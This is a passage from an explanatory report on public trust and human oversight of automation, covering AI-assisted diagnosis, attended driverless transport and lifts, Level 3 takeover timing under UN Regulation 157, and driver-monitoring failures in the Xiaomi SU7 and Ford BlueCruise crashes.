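| AI diagnosis, seen after the doctor's own assessment | 5.35 | 5.67 |

When the AI only highlighted features, trust was almost the same whether the doctor judged before or after seeing its output. When the AI suggested a diagnosis, having the doctor judge first raised trust by about half a point, and trust was no longer significantly lower than with highlighting. Participants' comments suggest this was because many worried that a wrong suggestion would sway the doctor, and saw two independent opinions as safer than one joint opinion. In this experiment, participants trusted a doctor who used AI highlights more than one who used no AI, so they were not simply averse to AI.

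Willingness to follow the advice changed less than trust did, the reverse of the smartwatch ratings. Judging first raised willingness by about 0.3 points for an AI diagnosis, which was not statistically significant. Every story ended with a worrying result that called for treatment, and people may follow such advice as a precaution even if they dislike how the doctor arrived at it. Advice to do nothing might have tested their willingness more.

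The participants were about 25 on average, and many combined a job with part-time study, so their reactions may differ from those of typical glaucoma patients. They also read an explicit description of the order in which the doctor worked, yet about one in eight of the people who started the second survey failed the question about it. A real patient could easily miss the order unless the doctor mentioned it, and some participants said that hearing the doctor's own assessment first reassured them. Forming an independent opinion without telling the patient may help a doctor make fewer mistakes, but would probably earn little extra trust.

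### Staff on driverless trains

Polls on transport also show a preference for human presence, though they do not isolate it as well as the medical experiments. YouGov found that most Londoners would be comfortable on self-driving trains and Tubes, especially with a member of staff on board who would not be driving. Passengers may want staff to help in an evacuation, protect them from other passengers or explain a delay, none of which depends on how well the train drives itself.

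Londoners have also had time to get used to automated trains, because the Docklands Light Railway has run them with staff on board since 1987. Their greater unease about self-driving cars may therefore reflect unfamiliarity and the hazards of open roads as much as the lack of staff.

When YouGov surveyed 1,053 Londoners for the London Assembly and the Greater London Authority in June 2026, 42% opposed autonomous passenger vehicles in the city and 29% supported them. The most common concern, at 48%, was how the vehicles would respond to unexpected situations such as emergencies. An attendant could plausibly help with that, but in a taxi would take up a seat and cost about as much as a driver.

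In an earlier YouGov poll of 1,000 British adults, in October 2025, 85% preferred a taxi with a human driver and 6% preferred a driverless one, given the same price and convenience. The question did not hold safety equal, so the result combines a liking for human company with a belief that people drive better. In the same poll, 59% said they would not feel comfortable in a driverless taxi under any circumstances. The other reported answer options concerned only the weather, so the poll does not show how many of that 59% would accept a ride with an attendant.

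### Lift attendants

Lifts went through a similar change in the twentieth century. *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism* (Henn, 2015) tells the popular version of the story with the lift historian Lee Gray. Lifts without operators appeared in about 1900, and people who stepped into them stepped straight back out to look for the operator. In 1945 a strike by New York's lift operators kept one and a half million office workers from their jobs, and building owners demanded a change. Manufacturers advertised lifts with pictures of children and grandmothers riding alone, and fitted recorded voices, red stop buttons and emergency telephones. By Henn's account, the public took more than 50 years to accept lifts without operators.

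Gray's own articles suggest that fear explains only part of that delay. In *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, Gray describes how passengers in the first automatic lifts had to open and close the doors themselves. The car answered one call at a time and stopped level with the floor reliably only at low speeds. Owners had a strong financial reason to adopt something better, since an Otis engineer estimated in 1927 that operators for two lifts running day and night cost about $4,000 a year.

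Time's *GOODS & SERVICES* reported that when Otis installed electronic controls in an Illinois office building, the company said they made self-service lifts practical in busy offices for the first time. But Joshua Shirley, an Otis construction supervisor, thought lifts without operators were unsuitable for heavy office traffic, according to Elevator World's *1950s Innovations in Elevator Cab Design*. In a 1950 patent application, he proposed that operators at a console watch each car by television, ask passengers for their floor and dispatch the car remotely.

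Passengers' fear mattered more once lifts could run themselves, and many new automatic lifts kept operators largely to reassure people. Elevator World's *Talking Elevators* quotes a 1954 *New Yorker* report, which said that operators would stay until owners believed that tenants "have become brave enough to do their own button pushing". A recorded voice was a cheaper substitute, with standard messages such as "Be calm; a protective device is now in operation". *The New Yorker* expected owners to silence it once riders had gained confidence.

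The operators probably did not make those lifts safer. In a 1953 patent application, the engineer Charles Lerch called automatic lifts "substantially safer" than manual ones because door operation and floor levelling no longer depended on human judgement. Lerch was promoting an invention for such lifts and gave no accident figures. If he was right, passengers took comfort from having an operator even though manual operation had become less safe than automatic operation.

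None of these accounts measures riders' trust, and better controls, advertising, recorded voices and emergency telephones all spread over the same period, so it is unclear which of them won people over. The history does show that a strong preference for an attendant can fade as a technology becomes familiar, which a one-time survey would miss. The preference has not vanished entirely. Elevator World's *The Same as It Was* reports protests over a plan to reassign two dozen lift operators at five of New York's deepest subway stations.

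### Do imagined choices predict real ones?

The main objection to the medical experiments is that nobody in them received a diagnosis. Bracic and colleagues acknowledge that preferences in an online survey may not match behaviour. There is some evidence that the two can match. Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, compared survey answers about immigrants' citizenship applications with Swiss voters' decisions on real ones. Surveys that showed two applicants side by side came closest, with estimates on average within 2 percentage points of the real effects. The rash survey used the same side-by-side format. In health care, *Location, location, location*, a UK study of COVID-19 vaccination, cites research in which choice experiments accurately predicted treatment and vaccination decisions. But such checks are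 scarce, and their results are mixed.

The Swiss comparison is also a favourable case, because the voters read short written profiles of the applicants, much as survey respondents do. Patients rarely see anything like the rash survey's table of features. They can see whether a clinician is in the room, but clinics seldom tell them how well an AI system performs or who certified it. Human presence may therefore matter more in practice, relative to accuracy, than the survey suggests.

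Price and waiting time can also lead people to choose an AI visit, but all the visits in the survey had the same price and none involved a longer wait. In a rural area with few doctors, seeing a clinician could mean waiting weeks, and some people who chose a clinician in the survey would presumably accept an AI visit the next day instead.

Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues report another result from Longoni and Bonezzi, in which 40% of people signed up for a diagnosis from a health care provider and 26% for one from AI. This is the closest thing to field evidence here, because signing up takes more commitment than rating an imaginary visit. But it compares a human with a machine, so it does not show how much a clinician adds to an AI service. To measure that, a clinic could offer patients real AI appointments, randomly vary whether a clinician attends, state the AI's accuracy in every offer, and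 count the bookings.

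## Handing control back to the driver

In a Level 3 car, the human safeguard is the driver, who may be watching a film when a takeover request comes. The arrangement works only if the driver responds in time, or if the car can handle the situation safely when they don't.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on this handover. It distinguishes two intervals that both start when the system asks the driver to take over. The takeover time ends with the driver's first deliberate steering or braking input, and the time budget ends when the system can no longer handle the situation. A carmaker can set the time budget by deciding how early the system makes the request, but can only influence the takeover time.

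### The steps of a takeover

Suppose a Level 3 car is driving itself along a motorway at 100 km/h while its driver watches a video on the central screen. Ahead, roadworks have removed the lane markings the car needs. The car detects this limit and issues a takeover request, usually a combination of sound, text and vibration. It can give plenty of notice when a limit is on the map from the start, such as the driver's planned motorway exit, but it can't detect others, such as a load falling from a lorry, until its sensors pick them up.

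The driver now has to stop watching the video, look up, and put their hands on the wheel and a foot over the pedals. According to research that Liang and colleagues cite, this physical part varies little between situations, perhaps because much of it is reflex. Regaining awareness of the road is harder. The driver has to find the cars alongside and behind, work out why the request came, and choose between braking and changing lanes.

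Takeover time ends with the first deliberate input, which researchers usually record when the steering wheel turns more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal passes 10% of its travel. But a driver who has just touched the brake still has to slow down smoothly, hold the lane and get past the roadworks. Liang and colleagues call the time for this the takeover buffer, so that

time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

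If the driver does not respond, the car performs a fallback manoeuvre, normally slowing to a stop with its hazard lights on.

### How long drivers take

The best-known figures come from a 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, which covered 520 cases from 129 studies. Liang and colleagues report that mean takeover times in those studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. These are group averages, so some individual drivers took even longer.

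Response times are also right-skewed. Most drivers respond within a few seconds of each other, but a minority take far longer. A carmaker that designs for the average driver will therefore give the slowest ones too little time to take control.

Liang and colleagues identify 23 factors that affect takeover time, including traffic. In a 2016 experiment by Körber and colleagues, young drivers with no other task took over in an average of 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. Talking on the phone added less than half a second. The form of the request also matters. In a 2019 experiment by Yoon and colleagues, people watching a video took 2.42 seconds to respond to a visual request and 1.95 seconds when sound and vibration accompanied it. The evidence on age is mixed. One study found that older drivers who had been reading took 0.7 seconds longer than younger ones, but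 Körber and colleagues found no significant difference.

In most of these groups the standard deviation was about a second or more, so response times varied more between drivers than average times did between signals. A better signal helps, but it cannot make up for the difference between slow and fast responders.

Drivers seem to take over faster on real roads than in simulators. Across 1,143 cases that four manufacturers reported from tests in California, they took about 1.14 seconds on average. Liang and colleagues treat the gap as a warning about applying simulator results to real cars. But these were test drivers whose job was to watch the road, so we can probably learn little from their times about how quickly someone absorbed in a film would take over.

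### How much time is enough

*Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, 2026) reports that experiments usually give drivers seven seconds to take back control, while Mercedes gave its customers ten on the road. Those three extra seconds could matter.

Suppose takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve. This gives the long right-hand tail that researchers observe. Let the median be 2.5 seconds and the standard deviation of the logarithm 0.6. The mean is then about 3 seconds, close to the published average. The share of drivers who miss a budget of b seconds is

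P(T > b) = 1 − Φ(ln(b / 2.5) / 0.6)

where T is takeover time, ln is the natural logarithm and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a budget of 5 seconds, ln(2) / 0.6 is 1.16, and about 12% of a normal distribution lies above that point.

The driver also needs a buffer beyond the time it takes to make a first input. One experiment in the review compared buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds and found that 4 seconds was the shortest that kept collisions below the researchers' chosen limit. The last column of the table uses this 4-second buffer.

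| Time budget | No input within the budget | Less than 4 seconds left after the first input, or no input |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 12% | 94% |
| 7 seconds | 4% | 38% |
| 10 seconds | 1% | 7% |
| 15 seconds | 0.1% | 0.7% |

Seven seconds looks adequate for nearly everyone by the first measure, but by the second measure it leaves more than a third of drivers rushed. This fits the review's findings that drivers given seven seconds had a poor grasp of their surroundings and that seven seconds may not be enough for most drivers in real traffic.

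The estimated share of drivers who miss a ten-second budget depends heavily on the assumed spread. With a log standard deviation of 0.8 instead of 0.6, about 4% would miss it, and with 0.4, fewer than 1 in 3,000 would. An experiment with 40 participants can estimate the median well but provides almost no information about the slowest 1%, who matter most for safety.

Drivers also respond faster when they have less time, whereas the example assumes that their response time is fixed. In one experiment, drivers responded in 2.10 seconds on average when they had 5 seconds and in 2.89 seconds when they had 7. Hurried drivers tend to brake or swerve too hard, so a short takeover time can be a sign of a bad takeover.

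Longer time budgets might also do harm. Liang and colleagues propose an inverted U, in which outcomes improve as the budget grows beyond the driver's takeover time, peak, and then decline gently. Past the peak, safety stays high but the driver's experience gets worse. A driver who looks up and sees an empty road may think the takeover request is a false alarm and, in the worst case, ignore it.

The curve is a hypothesis, and the evidence for its two sides is uneven. Many experiments show that very short budgets lead to poor takeovers. Liang and colleagues list the budgets tested and recommended in eleven example studies, and the recommendations range from 5 to 15 seconds. In eight of these studies, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested, so those experiments could not have shown that a budget was too long. One study tested budgets of up to 60 seconds and found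 10 acceptable. In another, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15. The right length also depends on speed, since one study found seven seconds too long at 80 km/h but suitable at 100 to 130 km/h.

Liang and colleagues favour adaptive time budgets, in which the car predicts how long each driver will need and adds a buffer. A driver reading a book in dense traffic would get an earlier request than one already watching the road. But the prediction must account for drivers responding more slowly when they have more time, and errors matter most for the slow drivers the method is supposed to protect. The car must also predict when it will reach its operating limit. Liang and colleagues therefore restrict the idea to planned, low-urgency takeovers and leave sudden obstacles to automatic fallback.

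### Ten seconds in UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane-keeping systems, contains the main international rules for Level 3 motorway driving. On roads with separated carriageways and no pedestrians or cyclists, the original version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and the current one allows up to 130 km/h.

The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand". As soon as the car issues one, it must shut off any film or game on its built-in screens. It must keep driving while it waits for the driver, though it may slow down. Normally it may not stop. If the driver has not responded, the car must make the request more insistent within 4 seconds. In the invented distribution above, about 22% of drivers would not have acted by then.

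The fallback, a "minimum risk manoeuvre", may start no earlier than 10 seconds after the request, but it may start at once if the car or its driving system has a severe failure. The car switches on its hazard lights and should brake no harder than 4 m/s², which is firm but well short of an emergency stop. It should stop in the safest place it can reach, which may be the hard shoulder if the system can change lanes by itself, or otherwise its own lane.

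For a planned limit such as a motorway exit, the request to take over must come early enough for the car to stop before the limit if the driver doesn't respond. A car that waits 10 seconds for a response without slowing from 130 km/h covers about 361 metres, and braking at 4 m/s² takes another 9 seconds and 163 metres. The request therefore has to come about 19 seconds and more than half a kilometre before the limit.

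Under the United Nations rules, these ten seconds therefore end with a controlled stop, whereas the ten-second budget in simulator experiments typically ends at an obstacle, and a driver who responds too late may crash. If 1% of drivers fail to respond in time, 1% of requests end with a car stopping, perhaps in a live motorway lane. That is dangerous because other drivers may not expect it, but it is much less dangerous than an uncontrolled car.

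The rules also do not guarantee ten seconds' warning before every hazard. If a load falls from a lorry, the car must issue the takeover request when it detects the load, which may be only three seconds away. The regulation requires the system to avoid any reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision, so it must then brake or steer itself, and good Level 3 design therefore depends less on drivers reacting quickly than the word "takeover" suggests.

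In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), one aim is to strengthen trust among governments, industry and the public. Detailed rules may do little to reassure passengers, since few are likely to know how long a car must wait before it stops.

### What takeovers do to drivers' trust

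A takeover request could lower a driver's trust or make it more accurate. Simulator experiments by Kraus et al. suggested that the loss is brief. Trust rose gradually over the first minutes of automated driving, dipped after a takeover or a malfunction, and recovered as the drive went on without further trouble. In the second experiment, drivers who had received clear information about the system beforehand showed no dip in trust after a malfunction.

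Later work has looked at what happens when the driver gets no request to take over. *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes* (Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 50 people aged 19 to 39. Each took four simulator drives in a Level 3 car that followed another vehicle at a safe distance and then, without explanation, began to tailgate it. In only two of the drives, a message told the driver to brake when the gap became dangerous.

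Trust averaged 4.66 out of 7 after drives with the warning and 3.90 after drives without it. The warning raised trust more in light traffic (from 3.89 to 4.96) than in heavy traffic (from 3.89 to 4.35). Drivers seem to judge a faulty car less harshly if it warns them about the fault, although the three-item score also covered how well they understood the system and how much they agreed with its decisions.

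By the end of the session, the share of participants who agreed that they would feel safe in an automated vehicle had fallen from 74% to 28%. They had just experienced four faults in about 20 minutes of driving, and a car that behaves like that deserves less trust. Nobody drove a fault-free version for comparison, so the experiment cannot show how much of the drop came from the silent failures and how much from the tailgating itself. It also ended too soon to show whether participants' trust recovered.

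*When there is no rush to take over* (2026) tested a three-stage takeover request at a motorway exit, with 32 people in a simulator. The car first told drivers that the exit was coming, then warned them to prepare, and finally told them to take over. With the staged request, drivers looked at the road and took over sooner than with a single request, and they reported more trust and less mental workload. The performance benefits were greatest for women and for people who waited until the final command to act. Staging may also help with the false-alarm problem, because a driver who knows that an exit is two kilometres away has no reason to think the request is a mistake.

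A similar idea is to warn drivers when the car may not be able to handle a situation. Tekkesinoglu and Kunze (2025), in *Investigating factors influencing takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, showed 60 people simulated takeovers online, some with an alert about the system's uncertainty before the takeover request. With the alert, people rated their notice time and preparedness higher and better understood why the request had come. Their trust in the car, tiredness and stress also had less influence on how the takeover went. This weaker influence is arguably more useful than a rise in trust, since a safe handover should not depend on the driver's attitude. But the alert only modestly reduced the difficulty of switching tasks, and an online simulation cannot show whether people would have controlled a real car better.

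The layout of the display also seems to matter. In Wu and Li (2025), *Autonomous Driving Takeover Requests*, both the timing and the screen position of cues affected trust. Cues in the centre supported trust more in urgent situations, such as an accident ahead, while cues on the right did so in less urgent ones, such as roadworks. This difference could easily depend on the car or on where drivers are used to looking, so the finding needs replicating before designers rely on it.

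All these studies measured operator trust, mostly in simulators, where a mistake harms no one. They do support the conclusion that early takeover requests that include an explanation can improve both the takeover and the driver's opinion of the car.

Drivers also take over when they don't need to. A driver who takes the wheel while the car is handling a junction correctly may lose the safety benefit of automation and start driving before they have understood the traffic. The University of Minnesota's *Trust vs. takeover* describes an online survey of 271 licensed drivers in the state, who watched simulated videos of a Level 3 car passing through roundabouts, roadworks, ordinary junctions and J-turns. A J-turn replaces a direct crossing of a fast road with a right turn followed by a U-turn. After each video, the drivers said whether they would have taken control.

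Respondents' attitudes predicted their answers better than the road layout did. People who already used adaptive cruise control or lane assistance trusted the car more, and people who thought J-turns were a good idea were more willing to let it drive through one. Nichole Morris, who led the research, concluded that public education will be important. She may be right, but the survey doesn't show this, because people who already trust automation are more likely to buy cars that have it.

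### The Xiaomi SU7 crash

On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 electric car hit a concrete barrier at roadworks on an expressway in Anhui, China. It caught fire, and the three people inside died. The car had been using Xiaomi's navigation-assisted driving feature at 116 km/h.

Xiaomi published a timeline from the car's data three days later. At 22:44:24 the system warned of an obstacle and began to slow the car. One second later the driver took control, turning the wheel and pressing the brake. The car struck the barrier between 22:44:26 and 22:44:28, two to four seconds after the warning. Its last confirmed speed was about 97 km/h.

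The driver took over in about one second, well below the 2.72-second average, although timestamps in whole seconds make this figure imprecise. But the driver lacked a buffer of time and distance. Stopping from 116 km/h takes about four seconds and 65 metres even with hard braking on a dry road, so a perfect reaction to the warning might still have ended in a collision.

The Xiaomi SU7's feature was partial automation (Level 2), which does not entitle the driver to any set amount of time to take over. The driver had to notice the roadworks without help, and the warning was only an extra. The driver was also responsible for everything in the few seconds after it. A Level 3 system under the UN rules would have had to keep driving after asking the driver to take over, and do what it could to avoid the barrier.

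Buyers may not have known this. Chinese carmakers had been selling such features as "smart" or "intelligent" driving, and when a car follows a route and changes lanes by itself, it is not obvious that the driver must still watch the road. Gasgoo's *Mandatory NOA Standards Loom* (2026) describes years of competition over labels such as "L2.9" and "near-autonomous driving", which nobody had to verify. Drivers either have to watch the road or are allowed to look away, with nothing in between, but someone who takes "L2.9" to mean almost Level 3 might reasonably expect a warning close to what Level 3 provides.

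The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, points out in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that proving a vehicle can drive itself does not ensure that an ordinary person will know how to use it safely. It wants regulators to make the roles of "driver" and "fallback user" clear. Better takeover requests would not solve this problem, because someone who misunderstands their role may be looking away when no request is due. Driver monitoring is meant to keep Level 2 drivers attentive.

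Public reaction is harder to measure. Analysts' estimates suggest that Xiaomi's new car orders roughly halved between March and April 2025, but a sudden loss of trust is only one possible explanation. The high-performance SU7 Ultra went on sale at the end of February and probably lifted orders in March. Customers also faced waits of many months, and some may have been holding out for the YU7, an SUV due that summer. The fire and questions about whether the doors had opened also worried people, for reasons unrelated to driver assistance.

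When the YU7 went on sale in June, Xiaomi announced about 289,000 orders in the first hour. Some of those customers could still cancel, and the YU7 is a different model, but the figure makes a lasting collapse of trust in the company seem unlikely. Car orders also reflect opinions about price, style and brand as well as automation, so they are a poor substitute for asking drivers whether they still use the feature.

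### China's rules since the crash

In April 2025, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology met carmakers and told them to stop advertising driver assistance as "autonomous" or "smart" driving. It also restricted sending unfinished driving software to customers' cars for them to test. Only the testing rule could make the software itself safer, but accurate advertising could still prevent crashes if it corrects drivers' beliefs about the car and persuades them to keep watching the road.

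China has since turned to mandatory technical standards. Gasgoo reports that one of these, GB 47955, will stop carmakers from using unverified claims to promote navigation-assisted driving. According to TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026), another, GB 44721-2026, is the country's first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, and its final text became public around the start of September 2026.

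The same ministry still approved the country's first two Level 3 models in December 2025, nine months after the crash. One was a version of the Arcfox AlphaS, made by the state-owned carmaker BAIC. Xinhua's *Chinese smart cars accelerate from test track to commercial competition* (2026) reports that a fleet of these cars had covered more than 150,000 km on the road by mid-October 2026. That distance is enough to expose frequent faults but far too short to measure the rate of fatal crashes, since human drivers in rich countries typically cover more than 100 million km per road death.

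Guangdong province is urging carmakers to apply for Level 3 approval and road trials, according to Gasgoo's *Guangdong Province advances L3 autonomous driving access pilots* (2026). TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026) reported in early December 2026 that BYD, a large maker of electric cars, had several vehicles on the road under its new permit. At 120 km/h a car covers 333 metres in ten seconds, twice as far as at the 60 km/h limit of the first UN rules, so it has to detect its limits much farther ahead to give the driver the same notice.

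### Where Level 3 cars are on sale

Private buyers had very few chances to order a new Level 3 car by December 2026. In Europe, only BMW and Mercedes had recently offered one, and both have stopped. heise's *Autonomous Driving* reports that BMW charged €6,000 for a system that worked on motorways at up to 60 km/h, then dropped it from the revised 7 Series because it offered customers limited benefit and demand was weak. Mercedes had raised the top speed of its Drive Pilot system to 95 km/h in Germany before shelving it, according to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026). The revised S-Class has an advanced Level 2 system instead, so its driver has to watch the road again.

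China's first approvals, in December 2025, were for fleets run by designated operators on specified roads and did not allow general sale to the public. Lambert (2026) reports in *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027* that Volkswagen has a test permit in the Chinese city of Hefei and aims for deliveries in 2027. In the United States, Walford (2026) reports in *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ* that General Motors plans to introduce a system that lets drivers look away from the road on the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ. Mercedes is working on a later Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h), according to WardsAuto.

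S&P Global (2026) attributes customers' disappointment with Level 3 to limited usefulness and regular deactivation, at a price of €6,000 to €7,000. The retreat in Europe therefore does not show that drivers distrusted the system. Every deactivation means another handover, and a driver who pays for time to read but has to take over whenever traffic speeds up gets little reading done, even if each takeover is safe and they trust the car.

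## Supervising a car that steers itself

Few people can buy a Level 3 car, but many drive Level 2 cars, which may fail without issuing a takeover request. A Level 2 car can hold its lane and speed while heading for a stopped vehicle that its sensors have missed. The driver has to spot the vehicle, realise that the car is not slowing, and brake. Whether the driver is watching therefore matters more than how fast they can respond.

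### Why watching is harder than driving

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in process plants and aircraft decades before it reached cars. Engineers install automatic control because it does the job better than a person, then ask a person to check that it is working and to take over when it isn't. Citing vigilance experiments from 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. An alarm can monitor the process instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy figures without taking them in.

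Skills also fade without use. An expert operator who has spent months monitoring an automated plant may control it like a novice, and has to take over when something has gone wrong and the job is hardest. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process, but a driver who looks up from a screen may have two seconds. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human to step in, may need the most investment in operator training. Fading skill is probably a smaller problem for motorists than fading attention, since most of them still drive by hand on other roads.

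In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) attribute complacency, or too little checking of an automated system, to how people divide their attention. It appears when monitoring competes with manual tasks. Checking a system that nearly always works seldom reveals a problem, so people turn to the tasks that need them more. Both experts and beginners do this. The safety operator of an Uber test car had been looking away from the road before the car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

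Complacency can cancel out an improvement in the technology. Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake once every 100 hours and its driver looks away 10% of the time. The driver will miss the start of about one mistake every 1,000 hours. If engineers make the car four times as reliable but the driver now looks away 40% of the time, the driver will still miss about one every 1,000 hours.

Even a driver who is looking at the road may miss a hazard. In one laboratory study, people who watched brief clips of road scenes missed 57% of sudden, obvious hazards when only 1% of the scenes contained one. In another study, where half the scenes contained a hazard, people could usually detect it in under half a second. A stopped car on a quiet motorway at night is a rare event, more like the hazards in the first study.

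### The Ford BlueCruise crashes

Both laboratory studies appear in the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), an investigation of two collisions in 2024. In each, a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles. This Level 2 system lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped motorways, as long as they keep watching the road.

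| | San Antonio, Texas | Philadelphia, Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Date and time | 24 February, 9:48 pm | 3 March, 3:16 am |
| Speed at impact | 74.7 mph (120 km/h) | 72.4 mph (117 km/h) |
| Speed limit | 70 mph | 45 mph, in roadworks |
| Braking or evasive steering, by driver or car | None | None |
| Recorded gaze in the last 5 seconds | On the road for 1 second | On the road throughout |
| Last distraction alert | 8 seconds before impact | 26 seconds before impact |
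| Deaths | 1 | 2 |

Neither car slowed down, partly because of how Ford designed its cruise control. Above 65 mph (105 km/h), it does not brake for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving, because at such speeds they can mistake signs and bridges for stopped cars. Automatic emergency braking was on in both cars but never activated, and Ford told investigators that it would not expect current systems to react in such conditions. The owner's manual did not specifically mention the 65 mph cut-off, so the drivers may not have known how much of the braking was left to them.

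The Ford driver in San Antonio was following directions on the central screen to a charging station. The road was straight and lit, and the stopped Honda was in view for about 12 seconds. Another driver had already seen it and changed lanes. Police found no sign that the Ford driver was drunk. The Honda's driver, who died, had about four times the blood alcohol level at which Texas presumes impairment, which may be why the Honda had stopped there.

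NTSB estimated that the Ford driver in the Philadelphia crash had a blood alcohol level of 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, about twice the state's limit of 0.08. A blood test also found THC, the main psychoactive chemical in cannabis, but could not show how much it had impaired her. At the speed limit, she would have had a clear view of the stopped cars for nearly 8 seconds. At 71 mph she had about 5 seconds, and a car swerving around them may have reduced that further. A photograph from the driver-facing camera, taken two seconds before impact, shows her holding what looks like a phone.

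NTSB concluded that overreliance on the automation contributed to both crashes. The evidence is stronger for San Antonio, where the driver had put nearly 12,000 miles on the car and went back to the screen after two alerts. In Philadelphia, alcohol alone might explain the crash. NTSB interviewed neither Ford driver, so it inferred their reliance on the car from what they did. People also look at screens and phones when they steer for themselves, but on-road studies that NTSB cites found that drivers do so more with Level 2 systems running.

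Two crashes cannot show whether BlueCruise is more dangerous than ordinary driving. Dnistran reports in *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* that drivers have covered a billion hands-free miles with it. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Ford reported three fatal crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. That is few for the distance, but the count may be incomplete. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from an online forum two weeks later, and of the Philadelphia crash from the NTSB a month later.

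All three people who died were outside the Fords, whose drivers had only minor injuries. Other road users cannot control whether the driver behind them is watching, so to trust such cars they must also trust strangers to pay attention.

### How driver monitoring works

Both Fords had a driver monitoring system, which is supposed to prevent this kind of inattention. A camera on the steering column films the driver's face, and software estimates the direction of their gaze from their head and eyes. The software assigns the gaze to a zone, such as the windscreen, the central screen, the instrument panel or a footwell, and counts only the windscreen as watching the road.

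If the driver looks away from the road for 5 seconds, or 167 metres at the San Antonio driver's speed, the car displays a warning and usually sounds a chime. If the driver still does not look up, the car adds a continuous sound and a signal the driver can feel, and finally brakes to about 6 mph or to a stop. Some carmakers add a lockout, which disables the automation after the driver ignores repeated warnings, typically for the rest of the trip.

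Other systems have relied on a sensor that detects turning force on the steering wheel, which is poor evidence of where the driver is looking. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, followed 14 first-time users of Tesla's Autopilot for a month, when the system depended entirely on such a sensor. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* reports that they soon found ways round the sensor.

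Ford's camera avoids that weakness, but its timer reset whenever the camera registered a glance at the road as short as 0.2 seconds. The San Antonio driver's last 5 seconds show the consequence.

| Seconds | Driver looks at | Ford's timer at the end | Total time looking away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1.4 | Screen | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 1.4–1.8 | Road | 0 | 1.4 |
| 1.8–3.4 | Screen | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| 3.4–3.8 | Road | 0 | 3.0 |
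| 3.8–4.8 | Screen | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 4.8–5.0 | Road | 0 | 4.0 |

The timer never passed 1.6 seconds, so no alert was due, and the software classed the driver as attentive. Each look at the screen was also shorter than the 2-second maximum recommended in NHTSA's guidelines. Yet he spent four-fifths of the time looking away. He never looked at the road long enough to recognise a stopped car, though he later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention.

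To earn top ratings from Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, a car must detect when a driver has looked away for a total of 10 seconds within a 30-second period. Only a 2-second look at the road resets the count. If a driver kept repeating the sequence in the table, the car would count the driver as distracted after 12.4 seconds, while Ford's timer would never trigger an alert.

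A cumulative rule might still not have prevented the San Antonio crash. The driver had received alerts 29 and 8 seconds before impact, each after looking away for at least 5 seconds. Another chime might have changed little unless a slowdown or lockout followed. Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024) argue more generally in *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* that monitoring is only as effective as the safeguards it supports.

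The rule would have made no difference in Philadelphia, because the software recorded the driver's gaze as on the road throughout. NTSB investigators had a driver in the same model of car look at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. The system classified his gaze as on the windscreen every time, because the camera faces the driver and does not capture anything between the wheel and the windscreen. Euro NCAP's requirements cover phones held near the top of the wheel.

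NTSB recommended that NHTSA require Level 2 cars to add up a driver's short glances away from the road, tell whether the driver is looking at the road or at a phone held in front of it, and time alerts to minimize how long drivers look away. It asked Ford to make the same changes in new cars, keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is running, and tighten its speed control, which drivers could leave off or set to 20 mph above the limit. NTSB also recommended that Level 2 cars record more data and notify manufacturers of serious crashes, and that the US Department of Transportation issue design guidelines. It repeated its call for alcohol detection in all new vehicles.

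None of this is binding. The NTSB first asked for better data on automated driving in 2017, but by 2026 NHTSA had still not required carmakers to record it. The European Union has gone further on monitoring by requiring distraction warnings in all new cars from July 2026.

### Whether drivers accept being watched

Strict driver monitoring doesn't help if drivers switch it off. *Subaru drivers' experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system* (Cox, Teoh and Cicchino, 2025) reports a survey of 3,475 US owners of Subarus with a camera that checks for distraction and drowsiness. Most owners (87%) drove with the system on most or all of the time, and 70% wanted it in their next car. Only 4% had turned it off in their personal settings, most often because it gave too many alerts. In *Subaru owners see value in driver attention system* (IIHS, 2025), IIHS president David Harkey called this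 level of acceptance "a bit surprising and very encouraging".

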